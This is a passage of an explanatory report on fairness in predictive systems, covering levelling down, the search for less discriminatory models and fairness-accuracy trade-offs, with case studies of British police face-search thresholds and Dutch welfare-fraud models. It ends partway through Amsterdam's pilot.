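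These comparisons do not identify one best method. The method that changed outputs did well on several data sets, while some of the methods that change the training process barely improved fairness on unbalanced data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional methods consistently did better than newer ones that prompt a language model to make the predictions. The comparison used tables of personal data like those in lending or health care.

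### Making results worse for everyone

A system can become more equal without helping anybody. Suppose software that reads scans finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. If a designer lowers group A's rate to 70%, the false negative rates become equal, but 20 more of every 100 people with cancer in group A go undiagnosed and nobody in group B is better off.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. It argues that the usual methods encourage it because they require a measure such as recall to be equal across groups while keeping overall accuracy as high as possible. A method can meet that requirement either by raising the worse-served group's recall or by lowering the better-served group's.

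*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier studies of methods for making software fairer. In one, the methods made image software perform worse for every group, with the largest drop for the group it had served best. In the other, which covered images and text, the methods worsened results for the best-served group without improving them for the worst-served group.

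Chen and colleagues then tested eight methods on 44 tasks that used tables of personal data, such as predicting income, reoffending or need for health care. This time, gains for disadvantaged groups came with losses for advantaged groups. Depending on the method, disadvantaged groups' selection rates rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while advantaged groups' rates fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%.

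Moving ten places in the training programme from group A to group B reduces the total number of successes, but ten people in group B get a place. Because they benefit, the objection to levelling down does not apply. Whether the transfer is fair is open to argument. When the number of places is fixed, giving one group more places means giving another fewer.

When the number of places isn't fixed, Chen and colleagues suggest applying a correction only to the disadvantaged group. In their tests, this kept most of that group's gains and didn't change the other group's results. The overall selection rate averaged only 0.01 higher than when they applied the same correction to everyone. But an operator would need a legal basis for treating the groups differently and would have to pay for the extra selections.

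Image software can recognise one person correctly without failing to recognise another, so losses for one group are harder to justify than in decisions about a limited number of places. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods on seven data sets and found that simply training on randomly altered copies of the pictures improved both fairness and accuracy on several of them. Methods that added a penalty for unfairness during training showed clear trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. No method was best in every case, and ordinary training was sometimes as good as the specialised methods.

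Levelling down can also be the mathematically best way to meet a badly chosen criterion. Wilms and Heitz imagined a treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't, and a hospital that wants the average benefit to be similar in two groups. In their invented population, the best rule for meeting this goal gave the treatment to the members of one group who were least likely to be sick. Withholding it from the members most likely to be sick lowered that group's average benefit and brought it close to the other group's. No hospital would knowingly accept this rule, but a complicated model could follow it without anyone noticing.

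As with Meta's advertisements, the simplest protection is to compare each group's results before and after a correction. A designer can also limit how much worse any group's results may become, or choose the model with the best results for the worst-served group, which removes any reward for harming the others.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Besides changing the scores or thresholds, a developer can reduce a disparity by choosing a different model. Suppose, using invented figures, that 250 out of 500 applicants in each group are qualified, and two models each make 200 mistakes. The models are equally accurate, but they can make their mistakes about different people, so one may produce a smaller disparity than the other.

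| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified but rejected | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Unqualified but accepted | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Total accepted | 290 | 210 | 250 | 250 |
| Selection rate | 58% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

Both models are right 80% of the time, so an employer that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the first. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when different models are equally accurate. It arises partly because training involves chance. Starting from different random numbers or using a different part of the data can produce a different model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that designers can often train many equally accurate models and pick the one with the smallest disparity.

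Even models that make identical predictions can base them on different information. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made the same prediction for every person in the data, though one relied partly on gender and the other on income and tax history.

In American disparate-impact cases, an employer can lose for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), some legal scholars now argue that companies should search for an equally accurate, less discriminatory model before anyone sues. If one was easy to find, they say, the company can hardly claim that it needed the model it used.

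Sceptics reply that a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be a little better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping. The company states in advance what it costs to train one more model, c, and what a unit reduction in the disparity is worth, b. It keeps training models until

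expected reduction from one more model ≤ c ÷ b.

The company can't calculate the expected reduction directly, because it doesn't know what the models it hasn't trained would look like. The researchers' method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on the expected reduction, and this limit is very likely to be correct. The company could show it to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

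A simple calculation shows why the gains shrink. If training works like drawing models at random, and no two have exactly the same disparity, each of n + 1 models is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the last one beats all the others is therefore

1 ÷ (n + 1).

After 60 models, the chance that the next one will be the best so far is less than 2%. In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each new model added only a few hundredths of a percent. For several combinations of data and model type, the gain was already tiny after fewer than ten models.

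A search can therefore take few resources, but it may not find much. Every uncorrected model that Rodolfa and colleagues trained for the Kansas programme had a significant disparity, so choosing the best of them would not have been enough. Retraining the same kind of model also cannot fix a bad target or a missing input. Hays and colleagues suggest that a company at the stopping point should work on other parts of the design.

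The model that looks best in a search may also have done well on the test data partly by chance. If a company picks the model with the smallest disparity out of 100, part of the apparent improvement will probably vanish with new applicants. The company should measure the chosen model again on data it didn't use to make the choice.

The law does not specify how much a company must spend on a better alternative. The US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. Workers have to prove that the alternative exists, but they usually can't see the employer's model or data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) proposes a way to test whether an alternative exists, using a small sample of the training data and estimates of the original model's size and how much data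 the company trained it on.

### Measuring the trade-off for one's own model

Published results can't tell a designer what fairness will cost in a particular system, but the designer can measure it. After checking the target and choosing a fairness criterion, the designer draws a curve that shows the best quality available for each permitted gap between groups. For equal selection rates, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines a point on the curve as the model f with

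the highest accuracy such that |selection rate in A − selection rate in B| ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest gap the designer will allow. Accuracy can give way to another measure of quality, such as the number of people a programme helps.

Wilms and Heitz give a simple way to find the curve. The designer trains the best model possible without a fairness requirement, and uses it to estimate each person's probability of the outcome. The next step is to try many pairs of thresholds, one for each group, and record the quality and the gap that each pair produces. In their test on the Adult data, they tried 100 thresholds for each group, which makes 10,000 pairs. The curve consists of the pairs that no other pair beats on both quality and fairness. (If a decision can harm the people it selects, as in the example of the risky treatment, the designer should also check for rules that favour people with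 lower probabilities.)

This method needs only the probabilities in each group, so a reviewer may not have to see anyone's personal details. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also uses only probabilities. However, the curve will be in the wrong place if the model's probability estimates are wrong for even one group.

The curve is useful even where the law forbids separate thresholds. A system well below it could in principle be fairer, more accurate or both, so its designer should look for a better lawful model. A system on the curve can become fairer only by losing some accuracy, unless the designer finds better inputs, as when measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine improved the kidney formula.

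The designer should then repeat the calculation under different assumptions about the labels. In the training programme, let q be the true chance of success for the 60 applicants in group B whom the model scores at 0.2. Moving ten places to group B costs

7 − 10q

successes. The table shows how the curve changes with q.

| Gap in selection rates | Places for A and B | Successes if q = 0.2 | Successes if q = 0.45 | Successes if q = 0.7 |
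|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60 and 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 points | 55 and 45 | 67.5 | 68.75 | 70 |
| 0 points | 50 and 50 | 65 | 67.5 | 70 |

If the managers cannot tell which value of q is right, they could admit some of the low-scoring applicants from group B and see how they do. They would lose at most half a success for each place and would learn whether the records can be trusted.

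Published results should specify the data, target and fairness criterion used, with sample sizes and ranges of uncertainty for each group. They should also report harms to the people affected, such as missed diagnoses or nights in jail, because a change in accuracy can hide them. The system should be compared with whatever the operator does now. A model that is two percentage points less accurate because of a fairness rule may still be both fairer and more accurate than the staff it would assist.

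## Setting the threshold: face searches by British police

In 2024, British police chiefs learned that their national face-search software wrongly suggested Black and Asian people more often than white people. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the problem, but reversed the change a month later because officers were getting fewer leads.

### How a search works

The Police National Database combines records from forces across the United Kingdom, including about 19 million custody photographs. Officers search these photographs about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They start with a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, phone or doorbell. Software from the German company Cognitec scores how similar that face is to each photograph and lists the closest matches. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any likely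 match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting.

The threshold matters most when the person in the picture is not in the database. It allows the software to return an empty list, where otherwise it would always return an innocent person. A higher threshold produces more empty lists, including some for people who are in the database.

### The laboratory's test

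The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. For the resulting report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers reused photographs from a 2022 test of different software for London's Metropolitan Police. The photographs showed 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. The researchers searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the database also held another photograph of the same person, and in 3,914 it did not.

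The laboratory measured two rates at each threshold:

true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people in the database;

false positive identification rate = searches that return anybody ÷ searches for people not in the database.

The first is one minus the false negative rate. The second counts whole searches, each of which makes about 180,000 comparisons. The table converts both to cases per 1,000 searches.

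| Person in the picture | False matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.85 | Correct matches at 0.8 | Correct matches at 0.85 | Correct matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27 | 2 | 990 | 974 | 919 |
| White | 0.4 | 0 | 987 | 969 | 913 |
| Asian | 40 | 2 | 994 | 992 | 979 |
| Black | 55 | 6 | 992 | 968 | 869 |
| Black women | 99 | 12 | 994 | 980 | 901 |
| Black men | 4 | 0 | 989 | 953 | 830 |

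At 0.9 there were no false matches in any group.

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly all the false matches for Black people involved women, which testing by race alone would not have shown. The rate for Black women is uncertain because only 60 took part, but it is probably between about 48 and 150 per 1,000. The rate for white people is so close to zero that the exact ratio between the groups means little, though chance can't explain the gap.

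Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed 25 false matches per 1,000 searches and lost 16 correct ones. Raising it again to 0.9 removed only two more false matches and lost another 55 correct ones. On these pictures, 0.85 looks like the best compromise of the three settings. The laboratory found that the remaining gaps in false matches at 0.85 were not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few cases per 1,000.

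The highest threshold, 0.9, also created a new inequality. The software missed 170 of every 1,000 Black men who were in the database, compared with 95 of every 1,000 white men and 10 of every 1,000 Asian men. These misses mainly harm victims whose cases go unsolved. No threshold the laboratory tried made both kinds of error equal across groups.

Real searches differ from the test in ways that could change all these figures. The test pictures were in focus and showed the whole face, although the lighting was often uneven. The national database is about 100 times larger, so it contains far more lookalikes, and it doesn't hold equal numbers from each group. If its photographs follow the arrest figures for 2020 to 2022, which the laboratory cites, it has about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test did, and over 400 times as many of white men. False matches would then increase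 most for white men, so the real gap could be smaller than the measured one, but only a test on the full database could show whether it is.

### Who is harmed by a false match

A false match harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the picture, because they may become a suspect. The person in the picture isn't harmed, and may even escape because police are looking at somebody else. The person wrongly matched is usually of the same race and sex as the person in the picture, so when police search for a Black woman who isn't in the database, the risk falls mostly on other Black women.

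A person's risk of being wrongly flagged also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated that if searches followed the arrest figures, at a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list, although they accounted for only 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The laboratory notes that the mix of people in the pictures can affect who gets flagged more than the algorithm's bias does.

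People in the database have been in custody, but police have not necessarily charged them with anything. In January 2026, officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police have now taken a second photograph, which he fears could lead to more false matches.

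### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament from the policing minister (Jones, 2026). In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, to establish what happened next.

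Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. It acknowledged that the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said the change had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

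Few people outside the police and the Home Office could have challenged the decision when the council made it. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and published an updated version that December. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

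One chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf. Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that the aim is to balance fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office says that in the laboratory's test, the software found more than 99% of people who were in the database when used at the police setting. Of the thresholds the laboratory reported, only those of 0.8 or lower reached 99%, so police are probably using a setting at which the test found large racial differences.

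### Why the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure lost culprits

A drop of three-quarters in possible matches sounds like a drop of three-quarters in useful ones. But the figure counts every search that returned anyone, including searches that returned only innocent people. Let m be the share of searches in which the person really is in the database. The share returning a possible match is then

m × h + (1 − m) × w,

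where h is the share of searches for people in the database that return someone, and w is the false positive identification rate. The council's figures give only the total at each threshold, and very different values of m, h and w can produce the same total. The table shows two invented possibilities for 1,000 searches.

| | Right person found, before | Right person found, after | Only wrong people, before | Only wrong people, after |
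|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the lost matches were wrong | 150 | 135 | 410 | 5 |
| Most of the lost matches were right | 500 | 130 | 60 | 10 |

In both rows, raising the threshold cuts the number of searches that return someone from 560 to 140. The lost results include 15 correct matches in the first row and 370 in the second.

The laboratory's results may favour the first row more than real searches would. On its pictures, going from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of correct matches. A high threshold could reject many more true matches in real searches, because a blurred picture from a security camera may score poorly even against a photograph of the same person. The laboratory says the threshold may need adjusting to the quality of the images. This is the best argument for the reversal, and the police may be right about it.

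The laboratory's figures can't settle the question, because no pair of thresholds in its results would produce a fall from 56% to 14%. Real searches evidently give different results, either because the pictures are worse, which would support the police, or because the larger database produces more false matches, which would support their critics.

### The defence that people check the results

The Home Office's main defence is that people make every decision, not the software. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine a possible match, treat it as intelligence instead of evidence, and look for other information that supports it. If they always did this well, a false match would waste a few minutes of police time, and a low threshold would be easy to defend.

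The laboratory did not test human review, so its figures describe the lists before anyone has checked them. Even good reviewers might not remove the racial disparity. Suppose they reject 90% of false matches in every group. At a threshold of 0.8, false matches for Black women would fall from 99 to about 10 per 1,000 searches, and those for white women from about 1 to 0.1. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would not change. To reduce it, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of false matches for the groups in which the software makes more of them.

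Choudhury's arrest shows how the checks can fail. He says the man in the footage looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Thames Valley Police said officers arrested him based on their own visual assessment after the software matched him. The force apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or involved racial profiling. He spent nearly ten hours in custody, although he had offered evidence that he was in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary.

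Like the photo lineups in the American cases, the visual check was a weak safeguard because the software had already chosen Choudhury for his resemblance to the suspect. Checking where he had been would have provided independent evidence.

One arrest can't show how often this happens. Forces had not told the council of any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because forces may not have known about some or may not have connected them with the software. The force admitted to Choudhury that bias in the software might have contributed to his arrest, yet an officer told him there was no need to raise it for wider learning. In March 2026 the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary, in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), how many people police had arrested after a mistaken identification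 and how the Home Office kept track of them.

### What the inspectors found

The Home Office had asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to examine searches using existing pictures, officially called retrospective facial recognition (RFR). The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

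The inspectors also found operators searching with blurred pictures and pictures that showed several faces, which makes the software less reliable before the human check begins. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

These findings contradict the assurance that the safeguards protect everyone, because a rule that every officer must find further evidence offers little protection if some officers don't know about it. The findings do not show that human review usually fails, since the inspectors described the worst cases as few.

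Police run so many searches that even occasional failures matter. They ran 291,341 in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). About 590 searches a day therefore gave officers at least one person to check. Before the threshold went up in 2024, 56% of searches returned a possible match, though the two percentages may not cover the same searches.

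Without good records, nobody can calculate how often officers wrongly accept a match, and the inspectors found that police did not always log their use of the software. The ICO had similar concerns after its own audits in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator found police complied better with data protection rules when using live cameras than when running retrospective searches, and that it called for clearer records and checks on accuracy and bias.

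### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia as part of a £26 million national system. The National Physical Laboratory tested it and found that police can use it "at settings with no statistically significant bias", according to Jones. In March 2026 she said police would test it in operations in the coming months, and the results would inform decisions about wider use.

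The laboratory's finding doesn't show which settings the police will choose. The old software also had settings without significant racial bias in false matches. It produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.9, and no significant racial differences in them at 0.85. Bias returned because police chose a lower threshold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary whether police would have to keep the new algorithm within its unbiased settings.

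The new software could still make the choice much easier if it finds nearly as many culprits at an unbiased threshold as at a lower one, because police would then have little reason to use the lower one. A useful test report would give both rates for each group at every threshold police might use, based on pictures as poor as those they normally search with.

### Essex stops its cameras

Essex Police responded differently when it identified possible problems with accuracy and bias in another kind of face recognition, live systems that scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles someone on a watchlist. The force paused its deployments, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

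University of Cambridge researchers tested the facial recognition system for Essex Police by having 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the cameras correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. The cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than people from other ethnic groups, so a wanted person was more likely to be caught if they were Black.

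The cameras wrongly identified six people. Four of them were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the participants. If each false match had been equally likely to involve any participant, at least four of the six would have been Black only about one time in 27. This is a reason to look further, but six errors are too few to estimate how large the gap is. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the same technology found that it correctly matched Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

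Essex worked with the supplier to review and update the software, sought further academic advice and revised its procedures. By March 2026 it was confident it could start using the cameras again. Pausing the cameras was probably easier than pausing the national database would have been, since investigators in every force rely on the database to identify suspects. But the police chiefs could have taken the less drastic step of keeping the higher threshold while they found out how much it hindered investigations.

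### The government's plans

The inspectorate said legislation had not kept up with the technology, and that no comprehensive law governed its use. A week earlier, on 4 November 2026, the government had announced it would introduce one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for organisations that use face recognition, and an independent body that would take over the work of existing watchdogs, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

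The effect of these plans on decisions like the one in 2024 will depend on the details. An oversight body could require police to publish their threshold, report error rates by group and explain any change that increases a known bias. A general duty to use the technology fairly would add less, because public bodies already had a legal duty to consider equality when the council reversed its decision.

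### What data would settle the question

The police could use solved cases to measure how many more culprits the higher threshold misses. They would take several thousand old searches in which other evidence, such as DNA, later identified the person in the picture, and rerun them at both thresholds. The sample should include searches that originally found nobody, because using only successful ones would make the lower threshold look better than it is.

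To measure false matches, the police could remove each culprit's photographs from a copy of the database and repeat the searches. Anyone the software then returned would be the wrong person. This would test the real database with real pictures, and the police could report the results by race, sex and age.

They would also need to record, for each person the software returned, whether the operator rejected the match, whether officers visited, questioned or arrested the person, and how long they held them. The best threshold depends on these consequences. Police can justify accepting many false matches to find one more burglar if each leads only to a second look, but far fewer if they lead to nights in custody.

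At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share that return anyone means about 10,500 more searches return nobody. If one in ten of these would have found the right person at the lower threshold, the higher one loses about 1,050 correct leads a month and avoids about 9,450 lists containing only innocent people. The reversal could then be reasonable, provided officers reject nearly all the false matches. If only one in 200 would have found the right person, the higher threshold loses about 50 correct leads a month, and the reversal is very hard to defend.

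The same exercise could test compromises, such as a threshold of 0.85 or a lower threshold only for murder and other serious crimes, where missing the culprit does the most harm.

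## Deciding whether to deploy at all: Dutch welfare-fraud systems

Using a system may be wrong even if its designer has chosen the target, inputs, fairness criterion and threshold with care. Dutch authorities have had to decide whether to use three systems that selected benefit claimants for investigation. The national benefits office ran its model for more than six years, and Rotterdam ran one for four years. Amsterdam tried hard to make its model fair, but stopped during a live trial.

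### The childcare-benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, paid it in advance and checked later, so parents who had received too much had to repay the excess. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the office began to focus on fraud in 2011, partly for political reasons. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names.

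In 2013 the office introduced a model to choose which applications officials should check. Staff trained it on correct and incorrect applications, and it scored new ones from 0 to 1 using a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications each month but couldn't see which indicators had raised their scores.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The regulator could confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it dated from 2013. Being foreign could raise an applicant's score but was not enough by itself to make it high. Nationality was a poor measure of entitlement, because foreigners who live in the country lawfully can claim. Lawful residence would have been a more accurate indicator. The office dropped nationality in 2018 because it no longer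 improved the predictions.

Officials also used nationality without the model. In 2014, after a tip about fraud, they retrieved the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,074 people who had claimed for childcare. They did the same for Bulgarians. Between May 2018 and February 2019 they ran 213 searches in response to tips, and every search retrieved people's nationality.

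When the model selected an application, an official decided whether to delay payment, ask for documents, or cut or stop the benefit. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If officials attributed a parent's debt to intent or gross negligence, the office refused a repayment plan based on what the family could afford. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

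The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million: €750,000 for needlessly storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and €1 million each for the nationality indicator and the fraud searches, both of which it found discriminatory (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The fines were this large partly because the tax authority had misled the investigation. In July 2017 it said it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks, and it corrected this only in April 2019. A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 for a register of suspected fraudsters that the tax authority had kept unlawfully for years (Holla, *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG*, 2023).

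### Separating the model from the office that used it

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how often the office selected people of foreign and Dutch origin. The table, from its study *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, gives the selection rate for people of foreign origin as a multiple of the rate for people of Dutch origin.

| Method | 2014 | 2018 |
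|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Rule selecting people who received large payments | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Fraud investigations aimed at childcare providers | 16.1 | Ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 7.0 | 5.1 |

A programme of fraud investigations, not the model, produced the largest disparity, and even a simple rule about payment size produced a large one. These ratios describe whom the office selected and don't measure how often it was wrong. The institute considered them large enough to presume indirect discrimination by origin, which Dutch equal-treatment law counts as race. The tax authority therefore has to prove in individual complaints that it did not discriminate.

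The benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found that the model had selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefits. About 5,500 of them are recognised victims of the scandal. If there are 35,000 victims in total, that is roughly one in six, so most probably came to the office's attention in other ways.

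The study also compared 1,200 cases selected by the model with 1,200 that the office had selected by other methods, and found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. But they were harsh with both groups. When childcare claimants did not fully answer a request for documents, officials sent a reminder in only 71 of the model's 221 cases and 14 of the 197 others. Otherwise, their next step was to cut or stop the benefit.

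This is weak reassurance about the model, because a family selected by any method was exposed to the same treatment. The childcare comparison also used people selected by the rule about large payments, which itself picked out people of foreign origin 5.6 times as often. The comparison therefore can't show whether officials treated foreign and Dutch families alike. The office admits that its comparison group for rent benefits turned out to be unsuitable.

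The model sent some families, disproportionately foreign ones, into a system that punished small errors severely. The same biased model would have done much less damage if those errors had led to a phone call and a small correction.

### Rotterdam: 315 inputs and little accuracy

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some investigations only involved checking documents, but in others investigators visited people's homes, searched their laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

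Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its code. The city also gave them the training data by mistake. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how they tested the model. It had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood and about 20 measures of language, but not ethnicity. Of these, 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). One field recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

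The reporters scored everyone in the training data twice, changing only one characteristic. People were 2.2 times as likely to rank in the riskiest tenth when scored as having poor Dutch as when scored as having good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely when scored as women as when scored as men. When the reporters changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to rank in that tenth as a single Dutch man.

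In one example, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranks 16,815th on a list where the 30,000th person is the most suspicious. If he speaks Arabic but not Dutch, he moves up 3,396 places. Sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood adds 5,245, and a caseworker's doubts about his job prospects add 3,290. He then ranks above 27,000, which puts him at risk of investigation, though nothing in his profile is evidence of fraud.

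Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. In random checks, about 21% of claimants had broken a rule. If the evaluation means that the model's success rate was 1.5 times as high, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 people who had broken a rule, compared with 210 at random. The other 685 would have been investigated despite breaking no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That may be slightly harsh, but 105 more cases is a small gain for collecting so much personal information.

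The training data help explain the poor performance. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, but only 52 were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected scores more than any other input, and being young raised them. The label also didn't distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. Someone with poor Dutch may misunderstand a form, and a model trained on that label can learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of dishonesty.

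Rotterdam refused to release investigation results by group, so the reporters could not compare error rates. Migrants' higher scores might partly reflect more rule-breaking, or past investigations that concentrated on migrants. The city could have checked these explanations by looking only at the people it had selected at random.

Rotterdam accepted the main findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. The Pulitzer Center reports that auditors backed by the national government had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found the biases before using the model, by examining its categories in light of Dutch welfare history. The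 inputs included language skills and the length of someone's last relationship, which supports their point.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening, so that investigators would examine fewer applications and find problems in a higher share of them. The city predicted that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

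The model used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims. The designers left out sex, nationality, age and postcode, and chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to explain. They trained it on records of 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher whom the city consulted, warned that those records could contain caseworkers' biases.

In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The table uses figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

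| Measure for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose the second measure. With a base rate of p,

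share wrongly flagged = false positive rate × (1 − p).

The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants had done something wrong. The city measured wrongly flagged applicants as a share of everyone in their group, which understated the disparity for innocent migrants. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged by that measure, but 70% more likely by the false positive rate, which counts only applicants who had done nothing wrong. A model that wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group would have met the city's criterion, yet it would have flagged 37% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 28% of innocent Dutch applicants.

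Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training examples according to whether the person had a Western nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But positive predictive values moved further apart, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

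### The live pilot and the decision to stop

Between June and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at choosing applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

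A plausible reason for the excess of flags is that more than half of the training examples had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A threshold that suited the training examples was too low in actual use, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

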